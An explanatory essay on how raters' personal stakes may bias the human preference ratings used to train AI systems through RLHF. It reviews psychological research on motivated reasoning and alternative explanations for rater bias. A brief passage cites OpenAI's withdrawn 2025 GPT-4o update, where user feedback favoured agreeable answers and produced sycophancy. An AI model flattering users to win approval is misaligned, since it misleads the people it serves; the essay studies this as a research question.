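# How a Rater's Stake in the Result Changes Human Judgements of AI Outputs Used for Training

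## How human ratings train AI systems, and how raters come to have a stake

Companies train conversational AI systems partly on human judgements of the systems' outputs. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same question, or presses a thumbs-up button under a single answer, and the developer uses many such judgements to change how the system answers later. A *rater* is anyone who supplies one of these judgements, from a paid annotator to an ordinary user. This training works well only if raters choose the output that really is better. Some raters, however, have a *stake*, which is a reason to want an output to win that is separate from whether it is true or good. For example, the output may praise their own essay or defend the party they vote for. A *disinterested rater* neither gains nor loses, in money or self-image, from how the output fares.

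### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that was better at following instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Ratings came in after that:

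1. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.
2. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair counts as one comparison.
3. The researchers fitted a *reward model* to the comparisons. This is a second neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how highly raters would place that answer.
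4. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, to limit the damage from chasing a score that is only an estimate.

Nobody rates anything in the fourth step. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it scores answers that no human has read.

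The link between comparisons and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. If $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$, the difference is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, $σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Adding five to every score would not change any prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters.

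To fit the reward model, the researchers work back from choices to scores. For each comparison they compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the rater chose and $r_l$ is the score of the one the rater rejected, and they adjust the model to make the average loss small. With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. The less likely choice therefore changes the scores more. The loss doesn't depend on the reason for the choice, so a contractor who picks A for its accuracy and a user who picks A because it flatters him contribute the same data point.

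In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes rankings, which compare outputs, from ratings, which score one output alone. He says almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data. A thumbs-up gives a single bit of information about one answer, and developers can train on it with methods that don't need pairs. Lambert also says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to check against, as with two poems about a goldfish. This makes the effect of a rater's stake harder to study, because these tasks have no answer key that would expose a biased rater.

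Human ratings are one of several signals used to train AI systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company weighs correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers when it sets rewards. How much a biased rating matters depends partly on how much weight human ratings get.

### Who rates, and what they might want

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the practice continues. Anthropic writes in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5 model, released in July 2026, that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Such contractors mostly judge answers to other people's questions. The InstructGPT contractors could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer, and for most prompts they had no evident reason to want a particular answer to win.

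A flat fee per comparison gives contractors no reason to favour either answer, but the way they are hired can. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. A contractor who expects future work to depend on such agreement has a reason to pick whichever answer the researchers would pick. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the paid job and the identity of the employer all influenced the preferences they collected. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so there was usually no second judgement to compare with a biased one.

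Users, by contrast, rate answers to their own questions, often about their work, health or quarrels. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training. OpenAI (2025) says its RLHF uses feedback from AI trainers, red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour), employees, and users whose settings allow it.

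Employees may want a model they have worked on to look good, or to behave as they think models should. Anthropic may train on data from its employees' use of internal models, though it does not specify whether that data includes ratings. At OpenAI, experienced model designers try out each candidate before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Those judgements influence whether a model is released, so they are less directly connected to training than a thumbs-up is.

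The role of outside experts is less clear. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes experienced professionals who created data representing real knowledge work, but it does not describe them as raters. People with the same background would be an obvious choice, though, to rate work that an ordinary contractor cannot judge. An accountant can tell whether a model's accounts are good, but she may also hope that the model cannot do her job. Neither company's training summary gives the number of ratings from each group, so outsiders cannot tell how common raters with a stake are.

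The stakes themselves fall into four kinds, and they cut across these groups.

The most obvious kind of stake is *material gain*. For example, a restaurant owner asks an assistant where to eat near the station, and it gives her two answers to choose between, one of which recommends her restaurant.

*Self-image* can give a rater a stake even when no money is involved. Suppose a man asks for an opinion on his own short story and compares two replies, one that calls it moving and one that lists the holes in its plot. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI reported that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

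*Loyalty to a side* can affect a rating even when the output does not mention the rater, as when a committed voter compares two summaries of a debate between candidates. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), in a review of what influences ratings, cites the closest finding in the research on ratings, which is that people prefer responses that agree with the user. Agreement is an imperfect measure of loyalty, since people can also enjoy hearing that they are right about a recipe, where no side is involved.

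The remaining kind of stake is an *interest in how the finished model will behave*. Ouyang and colleagues, discussing whose prompts shape the training data, give the example of a business customer that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, whatever those people want. If that customer's staff also rated answers, they would have a reason to reward replies that invite another message, even when a short reply would serve the user better. Such raters may not care about the answer they are rating. They are trying to influence the model's later answers, which makes deliberate misreporting easier to imagine than in the case of the man with the short story.

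### Influences that are not stakes

Many things affect ratings even when no one wants a particular result. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* notes that raters judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, that automatic judges built to mimic people favour longer responses, and that some judgements may change from one occasion to the next. Lambert adds that the framing of the comparison, the rater's culture and the interface also affect ratings. A five-point scale with a midpoint lets raters call two answers equal, whereas the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early Claude models forced them to choose.

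Some of the bias in trained models arises after the raters have finished. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models, meaning both reward models and language models used as judges. These models preferred the structured response in 89.5% of cases and the verbose one in 60.1%. Across all the biases tested, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A trained model's preference for lists and padding is therefore weak evidence about what its raters wanted.

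A rater's expectations and condition also matter. A rater who expects good work from a source may find it, even with no preference about the result, and a tired rater may stop reading halfway through. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, for example from reading disturbing material, leads raters to favour replies that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. In their illustrative example, raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that reply then rises by 3 points. If the two replies started level, it rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 between their scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

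Collecting more ratings does not remove such a shift, because the shift is always in the same direction. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also resemble one another, which makes the shift harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. All this remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk document strain mainly in content moderation and safety labelling, and they claim no direct evidence that it has changed anyone's preference ratings.

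Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's arithmetic would apply equally to a workforce in which a fifth of the judgements came from people with a shared stake, but the cause and the pattern to look for are different. A distressed rater may not want any particular answer to win, and they expect the effect of distress to grow with exposure to distressing material. A stake depends on how the content relates to the rater, so someone who has a stake when reviewing her own story can lose it within the same hour by moving on to a stranger's.

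That difference suggests a way to measure the effect of a stake. An output is *congenial* if its content is what the interested rater would like to be true. The *stake effect* is the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial outputs among interested raters, minus the same gap among disinterested raters. In an invented example, authors rate praise of their stories 6.0 on a seven-point scale and criticism 4.0, while strangers who read the same replies rate them 5.0 and 4.5. The gaps are 2.0 and 0.5, so the stake effect is 1.5. If the praise was also better written, that could affect both groups' ratings, and the subtraction removes any effect that is equal in both. It removes the effect of strain only if both groups work under the same conditions.

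### A gap in the research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, treats unreliable raters as an open research problem. Under "Systematic human error", its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists reasons why people might introduce consistent errors into a training signal: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, systematic cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. The list ends with "etc." and doesn't mention motivated judgement or raters' stakes. Both could count as cognitive biases, but the agenda's questions mostly concern raters who know less than the model they are judging. One is whether pooling many raters' answers would help. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions, but it helps less when raters all want the same result, because they tend to err in the same direction.

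In a related proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure. They name context effects, anchoring (the pull of an initial number on later estimates) and satisficing (settling for the first option that is good enough), but they too omit the rater's stake in the result. In an online discussion of its alignment team's agenda, UK AISI described a more abstract approach, which drops the assumption that human errors are unbiased and supposes instead that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. This approach doesn't specify what causes the errors, so errors that come from a stake would fit it.

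### Three explanations of a stake effect

If interested raters judge the same outputs differently from disinterested ones, the reason matters a good deal for training. Their stake may distort their judgement, they may have better information, or they may deliberately misreport what they think. A thumbs-up from the man with the short story could reflect any of these.

One way a stake can change ratings is by shifting raters' beliefs towards the conclusion they want. The raters still report what they believe, and this sincere error is called *motivated judgement*.

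Others reply that raters with a stake in the result often know more, or want different things. An author knows what he was trying to do in his story, and his preference for gentle criticism may reflect what helps him rather than an error in judgement.

Interested raters may also see the outputs much as anyone else would, but try to influence the result by giving ratings they do not believe. This is *strategic misreporting*, and their private judgement may be sound.

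## The view that a stake distorts honest judgement

On this view, a man who gives a thumbs-up to praise of his own short story may sincerely believe it is the better reply. He has compared both replies as fairly as he can, and would be surprised to hear that strangers prefer the one that lists the holes in his plot. The evidence that people can deceive themselves in this way comes from experiments in psychology, economics and law, in which people judged quiz players, medical tests and offenders. These experiments show that wanting a particular result can distort people's judgement, but they did not test ratings of AI output, so extending the finding to those ratings is an inference.

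### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), which describes how wishes could affect beliefs through ordinary reasoning. Many psychologists at the time doubted that wishes affected beliefs at all. Critics in the 1970s had argued that every supposed example could be explained without them. For instance, a student who blames a failed test on bad questions may find that plausible because he has usually done well. Kunda responded by identifying experiments that could not be explained this way.

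She distinguishes an *accuracy goal*, which is wanting the right conclusion whatever it is, from a *directional goal*, which is wanting a particular conclusion. A disinterested rater has an accuracy goal at most, and a stake adds a directional one. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the two goals as separate quantities, so a person can care a great deal about both. The person who wrote the short story may sincerely want to know whether it works and also want the answer to be yes.

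Accuracy goals make people think harder. In the studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements considered more alternatives and relied less on first impressions. In one of these studies, people grading essays used ethnic stereotypes less when they had a reason to be accurate. Directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion, affect reasoning by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. People see reasons that support their conclusion and don't notice that a different wish would have brought up different reasons.

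A central claim of Kunda's theory is that this distortion has a limit. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they can't, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. In one experiment, she and two colleagues led some people to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both introverts and extraverts then described themselves as closer to the trait they had been led to think was beneficial. But what they already knew about themselves limited the shift, and the extraverts still saw themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

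People's motives can bias their judgement only if they have some information with which to justify the conclusion they want. People who expect to date someone usually rate that person as more likeable, but Omoto and Borgida (1988) found no such effect among white men expecting to date a white woman. The men knew little about her except her preferences about things like food and colours. Kunda's explanation is that this gave them no basis for rating her as more likeable.

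The innocent explanation, that people with different stakes already held different beliefs, is least plausible when an experiment assigns the stakes at random. Klein and Kunda (1989) told people that they would play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent. Everyone saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. Future partners judged him better at history than future opponents did. Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, and a role gave no information about the man's ability, prior beliefs cannot account for the gap.

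Even the future opponents rated him above average, since they could hardly ignore a perfect score. But compared with the future partners, they thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck played a larger part in doing well. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. The participants' task was fairly close to a rater's, which is to look at a finished performance and say how good it is.

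### How a wish gets into a judgement

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her business plan is sound, and it gives her two replies, one yes and one no. She wants to choose the better reply, but she also wants the plan to be sound. That wish could affect her choice at three points.

Before judging either reply, the rater may remember the customers who liked her idea sooner than the ones who were indifferent. Kunda and her colleagues found that people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts, and slower to recall times when they had behaved like extraverts. In a meta-analysis of what people choose to read, Hart and colleagues (2009) found a similar bias. People were almost twice as likely to pick material that agreed with them as material that did not. That result doesn't separate the effect of wishes from that of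 existing beliefs, though, because people usually agree with what they would like to be true.

A rater with a stake in the answer checks bad news harder than good news. If a reply advises against her plan and cites a figure for her rent, she looks the figure up, which she would not have done if it had supported the plan. Ditto and Lopez demonstrated this kind of extra checking in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told people that a paper strip would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Some believed that a colour change meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so chance decided who got bad news. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's account on the website Decision Science News, people who were hoping for a change waited much longer before they accepted the result.

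The strip experiment has a weakness, which Kunda had already noticed in earlier studies with the same invented disease. Students tend to think they are healthier than average, so a result indicating illness is unexpected as well as unwelcome, and it is reasonable to question an unexpected result. Kunda (1987) tried to separate the effect of surprise from that of unwelcome news with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little, but not when the article described the risks as mild. Men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, showed no such difference.

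A later caffeine study came closer to the work of a rater. Sherman and Kunda (1989) gave people a detailed description of a study which found that caffeine either helped or hindered the progress of a serious disease, and asked them to assess its methods. People who had reason to dislike the finding named fewer strengths and gave lower marks to particular features of the study, even the prestige of the research institution. But they could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones.

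**She checks good news less carefully.** The "yes" reply also contains figures, but she accepts them without question. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. The first question is much easier to satisfy, because some support can be found for almost anything. In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him, and they could stop at any time. They stopped after a few cards when they disliked the student, but kept going when they liked him, looking for something nice to say.

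The same pattern appears with arguments. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), it is widely accepted that people take arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective. But those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments against their own position, and used the extra time mostly to find fault.

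Each of these steps seems reasonable to her. Checking a figure is good practice, and nobody has time to check them all. The bias comes from which figures she checks, and she would need to compare how she treated the two replies to see it.

### Learning your side before the evidence

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether having a side in a lawsuit changes how people read the evidence. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same case materials, and estimated what a judge would award. Some learned their side before reading. Others learned it only after giving their estimates, so it could not affect how they read the materials. Among participants who knew their side from the start, plaintiffs expected a higher award than defendants did, and the gap was much wider than among those who learned their side later.

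The researchers rewarded accurate predictions of the judge's award, so anyone who exaggerated for tactical reasons risked losing the reward. A sincere error is therefore the more likely explanation. The experiment does not show whether the error arose during reading or estimating, because the late group had no side during either. Kunda reports a result on accuracy goals that suggests it arose during reading. In two studies by Tetlock, telling people that they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias if they were told before they saw the evidence, but not if they were told afterwards, just before giving their judgement.

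However, the participants in Babcock and colleagues' study were role-playing, and they judged only one case, without a scoring guide. A critic could reasonably expect trained professionals with a proper scale to do better.

### Experts who thought one side had hired them

The best test of that expectation comes from forensic psychology. In American courts, each side can hire its own expert to assess how dangerous an offender is. The experts' ethical codes require them to reach the same opinion whoever pays them. In real cases, experts hired by opposite sides often disagree in the direction that suits their employers. This does not show that being hired changed their judgement, because a defence lawyer may look for an expert who already tends to give low risk scores. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can reveal partiality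 in experts but cannot explain it, because they are not true experiments.

For the experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists from several US states a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, 118 experts received the offer and agreed to do some paid consulting in exchange. The researchers paid 108 experts to review the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

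Every expert used genuine records to score the same four offenders on two instruments: the PCL-R, on which a clinician rates psychopathic traits, and the Static-99R, a more standardised tool for estimating how likely a man is to commit further sexual or violent offences. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap was larger on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the rater's judgement.

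Of the experiments on motivated judgement, this one most resembles paid rating of AI outputs. Like the experts in Murrie and colleagues' study, a contractor who ranks answers for a developer has some training, applies someone else's scale to someone else's material, and receives a fee. The experts had far more training than most contractors, but neither their training nor the scales prevented bias towards the side they believed had hired them, although the bias was smaller on the more standardised scale. Because the researchers assigned the sides, lawyers choosing sympathetic experts cannot explain the gap. The experts believed they were paid by a side that wanted a particular result, which is roughly the position of a contractor whose employer hopes its new model will beat a rival's.

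The experiment compared experts on opposing sides and had no neutral group. It therefore shows a gap between the two sides' scores, but not whether one group or both had moved away from the score a disinterested expert would give.

Murrie and colleagues' result also doesn't prove that the experts were sincere. An expert who hoped for more work from the same side had a reason to skew a score deliberately. Murrie thinks that most were unaware of what they were doing, and remarks in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* summarises several surveys that fit his reading, in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as possible remedies. But an expert who skewed scores deliberately might give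 the same answers. The result is therefore strong evidence that working for one side changes ratings, and weaker evidence that it does so by changing beliefs.

### Small effects and failed replications

The simplest way to study wishful thinking is to make an outcome desirable by chance and ask people whether they expect it. Marks (1951) had children draw from a pack containing some picture cards. The children knew how many pictures were in the pack, yet more of them predicted a picture when pictures won a point than when pictures lost one. In a meta-analysis of experiments of this kind, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) found a dependable effect when people made yes-or-no predictions about draws like these, but little good evidence of one in other settings.

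This result counts against any claim that people believe whatever they like. It is also hard to reconcile with Kunda's account, because a card draw offers nothing to search or scrutinise. A likely explanation is that people with no grounds for choosing have to guess, and what they want influences the guess. Kunda adds that a wish may change what people do with a probability without changing the probability they assign. For example, two people can agree that something has a 60% chance of happening, but one calls it fairly likely and the other calls it a toss-up.

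A rater who has to choose between two equally good answers is guessing, and one who scores an answer on a seven-point scale has to decide what "good" means. A stake in the result could shift the guess or the interpretation, changing the rating even if the rater noticed the same merits and faults as everyone else.

A more serious problem concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they have acted against their own views. Kunda called this research the most extensive evidence that directional goals bias reasoning. In the typical experiment, people agree to argue for something they oppose and afterwards oppose it less. In theory, this should happen mainly when they felt free to refuse. In 2024 a large group of laboratories repeated the procedure, and people who had a choice changed their views no more than people who had none. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers,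 van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, discusses what such a failure does and does not show. At the least, it removes some of the evidence Kunda relied on. Klein and Kunda's trivia game and the experiment with forensic experts do not depend on the dissonance research.

Attempts to repeat the finding about hired experts have had mixed results, according to the review in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026). Two groups of researchers found similar differences in experts' PCL-R scores in Canadian cases, but these were field studies, which cannot easily show what caused the differences. In the laboratory, Sauerland and colleagues shifted people's assessments of a witness by giving them a letter from one side or the other, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not reproduce the effect with the same letters.

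Otzipka and Volbert then ran an experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess whether testimony is credible. All read the same ambiguous file about alleged child sexual abuse. Beforehand, each received a letter and a summary of a phone call from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The group contacted by the court is a fair stand-in for disinterested raters, a group that Murrie and colleagues' experiment lacked.

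Participants rated the credibility of the allegations from 0 to 100. Among those who followed the usual German procedure, the average was 27.6 for people working for the alleged victim's lawyer, 24.2 for the court and 21.5 for the defence. This is the order the theory predicts, but over the whole sample the effect of who hired them was just short of statistical significance (p = .060).

Participants also named the evidence that mattered most to them, and coders scored each item −1 if it favoured the defence, 0 if it was neutral, and +1 if it favoured the alleged victim. The average score was 0.19 lower in the group working for the defence than in the group working for the alleged victim's lawyer, and the difference was only just significant (p = .047). Neither group differed significantly from the group working for the court.

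The choice of evidence shifted a little more clearly than the final rating did. This is consistent with Kunda's account, which places the bias in the selection of reasons, but the result is too weak to add much support. The ratings also had little room to shift, because experts in Germany learn to rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible, and all the groups gave low ratings.

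People may also have followed the hints in their letters without wanting either side to win. The defence's letter pointed out only weaknesses in the testimony, while the court's letter mentioned points on both sides. Murrie and colleagues' result would be easier to rely on if someone had repeated it with experts of the same standing and identical instructions for every group.

These results support a modest version of the view. In some well-controlled experiments, people's wishes shift their sincere judgements. The shifts are usually small compared with the effect of the evidence, and some of the best-known demonstrations have not held up. A small shift can still matter in training, where many ratings may err in the same direction, but the results do not justify assuming that every rater with a stake is badly biased.

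### What this predicts for ratings of AI output

If motivated judgement works as Kunda describes, raters with a stake will still notice quality. A man who wants to hear that his story is good should still reject a reply that praises a character who isn't in it. The stake should change a rater's choice mainly when the replies are close in quality.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater's wish for one answer to win changes his chance of picking it more when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose the wish adds 0.5 to the score he privately gives that answer. If the two answers would otherwise score the same, his chance of picking it rises from 50% to 62%. If it would otherwise score 3 lower, the chance rises only from about 5% to about 8%. Kunda's limit implies an even larger contrast, because the wish should add less than 0.5 when an answer is plainly bad.

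A stake should also distort judgement more when the question is vaguer. Murrie and colleagues found a larger gap on the more subjective instrument. Dunning and colleagues, in a study Kunda cites, found that people were more likely to call themselves above average on traits they could define for themselves, and less likely once they had to use a specific definition. Similarly, a rater asked which answer is more helpful can decide that encouragement is what helps, but has no such freedom when asked which answer gives the right date. Developers tend to use human preferences for the vaguer questions, where a stake can distort judgement most.

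Hutmacher and colleagues think the best predictor of motivated reasoning is how closely a question touches a person's identity or self-image, though they say researchers still need to test whether this holds in every case. If they are right, a novelist judging comments on her own novel should be more biased than a contractor whose small bonus depends on the result. But they also cite evidence of motivated reasoning in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self, so a purely financial stake may be enough to bias a rater.

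Motivated judgement should also affect how raters work. Raters with a stake should spend longer on answers they dislike, open more of the links in those answers and report more of the errors. The errors they report may well be real. If a developer asked these raters to explain their choices, the explanations would be sensible, because motivated reasoners try to build justifications that would satisfy an outsider. To find the bias, the developer would have to compare how each rater treated similar errors in answers they liked.

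Asking raters to try harder might not help either. Kunda suspected that when people want a particular answer, a strong wish to be accurate could bias their judgement further, because the extra effort might go into defending that answer. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this.

The lawsuit experiment suggests that a stake is more likely to distort ratings from users than ratings from contractors. A contractor could in principle rate two answers before learning which one came from her employer's model, but a user who asks about his own story knows it is his before he reads the reply.

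## The view that interested raters know more or simply want different things

A user who asks about his own story knows whom he wrote it for and what he was trying to do. If he prefers the gentler of two replies and strangers prefer the harsher one, the strangers may have misjudged the replies.

People could defend his rating in several ways. He may know facts that outsiders lack. He may want something different from a reply, and that preference could be exactly what the developer is trying to learn. Or he may have started with different beliefs and reached a different rating by sound reasoning. Any of these could produce a stake effect without wishful thinking distorting anyone's judgement. The evidence comes from political psychology, research on how readers interpret other people's writing, and two experiments in which people judged AI systems or a simulated car.

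### What affected people know

Suppose the restaurant owner has to choose between an answer that recommends her restaurant and one that recommends a rival that closed last month. She picks the first. She gains from that choice, but she also knows that the rival has closed, and a contractor in another city probably does not. InstructGPT's contractors also lacked relevant information, because they could not see where an answer would be used.

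In *Understanding Annotator Perception*, Yeo and Jaidka measured how much outsiders miss when they read about an experience. They collected 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases, and the writers recorded what they had felt and thought at the time. Then 365 trained annotators, two per review, rated what they inferred the writer had recorded. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately at best. Annotators did fairly well on whether the experience had been pleasant, but much worse on whether the writer had blamed circumstances for it. Models trained on the annotators' ratings were also 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the writers' own ratings at predicting whether the writers meant to recommend the product or buy it again.

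People, not AI systems, wrote these reviews, so the study does not show how well outsiders judge AI output. It also covers only questions on which the writer is the authority, such as whether a buyer blamed the shop. Knowing that does not make the buyer a good judge of whether the shop was at fault.

Sometimes the missing fact is about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from the edge. A rater who expects flawless driving should prefer the short road, but a rater who knows that the car drifts should prefer the long one, because a car trained to copy the short route may go over the edge.

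A test of the idea used a simulated agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on the preferences of a simulated rater who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, while training on the preferences of a rater who expected perfect control gave −8.5. But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, the rater who expected perfect control produced the better result. In real development, an engineer who works on a car has a stake in it and is also one of the people most likely to know that it drifts.

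However, private knowledge should sometimes count against the output the rater would like. The restaurant owner also knows that her kitchen closes at eight, so she should sometimes reject an answer that would send her customers. If interested raters know unwelcome facts as often as welcome ones, their ratings should differ from outsiders' in both directions. A gap that always favours the outputs raters would like needs a further explanation, for example that the owner has spent more time learning what is good about her restaurant than what is wrong with it. That imbalance could itself result from motivated reasoning.

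### When the preference is the target

RLHF usually treats a rater's choices as evidence of what the rater values. According to Dandekar and colleagues, the standard approach assumes that people choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. If they do, a stranger's disagreement does not show that the rater is wrong. One person may write stories to get published and another for pleasure, and they may reasonably want different comments on the same draft. A stranger who insists that the second writer needs a list of plot holes is assuming a goal that writer doesn't have.

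This is a good argument about tone, length and style. It is weaker when a reply also makes a claim. The man who chooses praise for his story may want encouragement whether or not the story is good, or he may want an honest verdict and believe the praise. If the praise is unfounded, his choice is a mistake by his own standard only in the second case. People often prefer advice that validates them, but a thumbs-up does not record why. A developer could find out by telling the man that the praise was unfounded and asking whether he still preferred it.

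The reference to long-term objectives also matters, because a writer may enjoy praise today and wish a year later that someone had told him about the plot holes.

Even a settled preference is mainly evidence about the person who holds it. A reward model trained on one writer's thumbs-up will also score replies to other writers, some of whom want blunt criticism. The argument also applies only when the output is for the rater. When the restaurant owner rates an answer that a traveller will read, a developer should not try to satisfy her wish for customers.

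### How different beliefs lead to different ratings

Two raters can disagree about a source even if neither wants anything from it. Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.5. A reliable source always answers a yes-or-no question correctly, and an unreliable one picks an answer at random. The source asserts a claim that a rater had thought true with probability $p$, and the rater must now estimate how likely the source is to be reliable.

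A reliable source asserts the claim only if it is true, which the rater gives a probability of $p$. An unreliable source asserts it half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{asserts the claim}) = \frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{p}{p + 0.5}.$$

A rater who thought the claim 80% likely should now give the source a 62% chance of being reliable (0.8/1.3). One who thought it 30% likely should give the source a 38% chance (0.3/0.8). If the source denies the claim instead, the same calculation applies with $1 - p$ in place of $p$.

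| Belief in the claim beforehand | Trust in the source if it asserts the claim | Trust in the source if it denies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 58% |

The stake effect is a problematic measure of bias because differences in prior belief can produce it on their own. Suppose supporters of a policy think it is 80% likely to work, while disinterested raters think it is 50% likely. The supporters trust a source that agrees with them 33 points more than one that disagrees, and the disinterested raters trust both equally. The stake effect is therefore 33 points, even though everyone has reasoned correctly and nobody's wishes have affected their judgement.

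A rater may give a source a low rating and still take its claim into account. After hearing the claim asserted, the rater who thought it 80% likely should move to 92%, and the one who thought it 30% likely should move to 56%. This narrows the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 36.

### Studies that cannot separate beliefs from wishes

This alternative is hard to rule out in much of the research on political bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study methods to everyone but tell some people that the study reached a conclusion their side would like and others that it reached the opposite conclusion. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but some people see it endorsed by their own party and others by the opposing party.

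Both designs assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups alike at the start but does not ensure that they then differ only in what they want to believe. Concluding that people's wishes changed their answers requires *excludability*, which means that the assignment affects answers only through those wishes. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often violate this condition, because changing the conclusion or the endorsement also changes other things that affect reasoning.

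In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand give an example from Kahan (2013). American participants took a short reasoning test that Kahan described as a measure of open-mindedness. He told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. Each group may have wanted to think well of its own side. But a person who already believed that climate sceptics were closed-minded would have had reason to doubt a test that found the opposite, just as the rater in the worked example doubted a source that made an unlikely claim.

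The same objection applies to Taber and Lodge's finding that people spend longer on arguments against their own position. It does not apply to Klein and Kunda's trivia game and does not easily explain the gap between the forensic experts, because the researchers assigned the stakes in both experiments.

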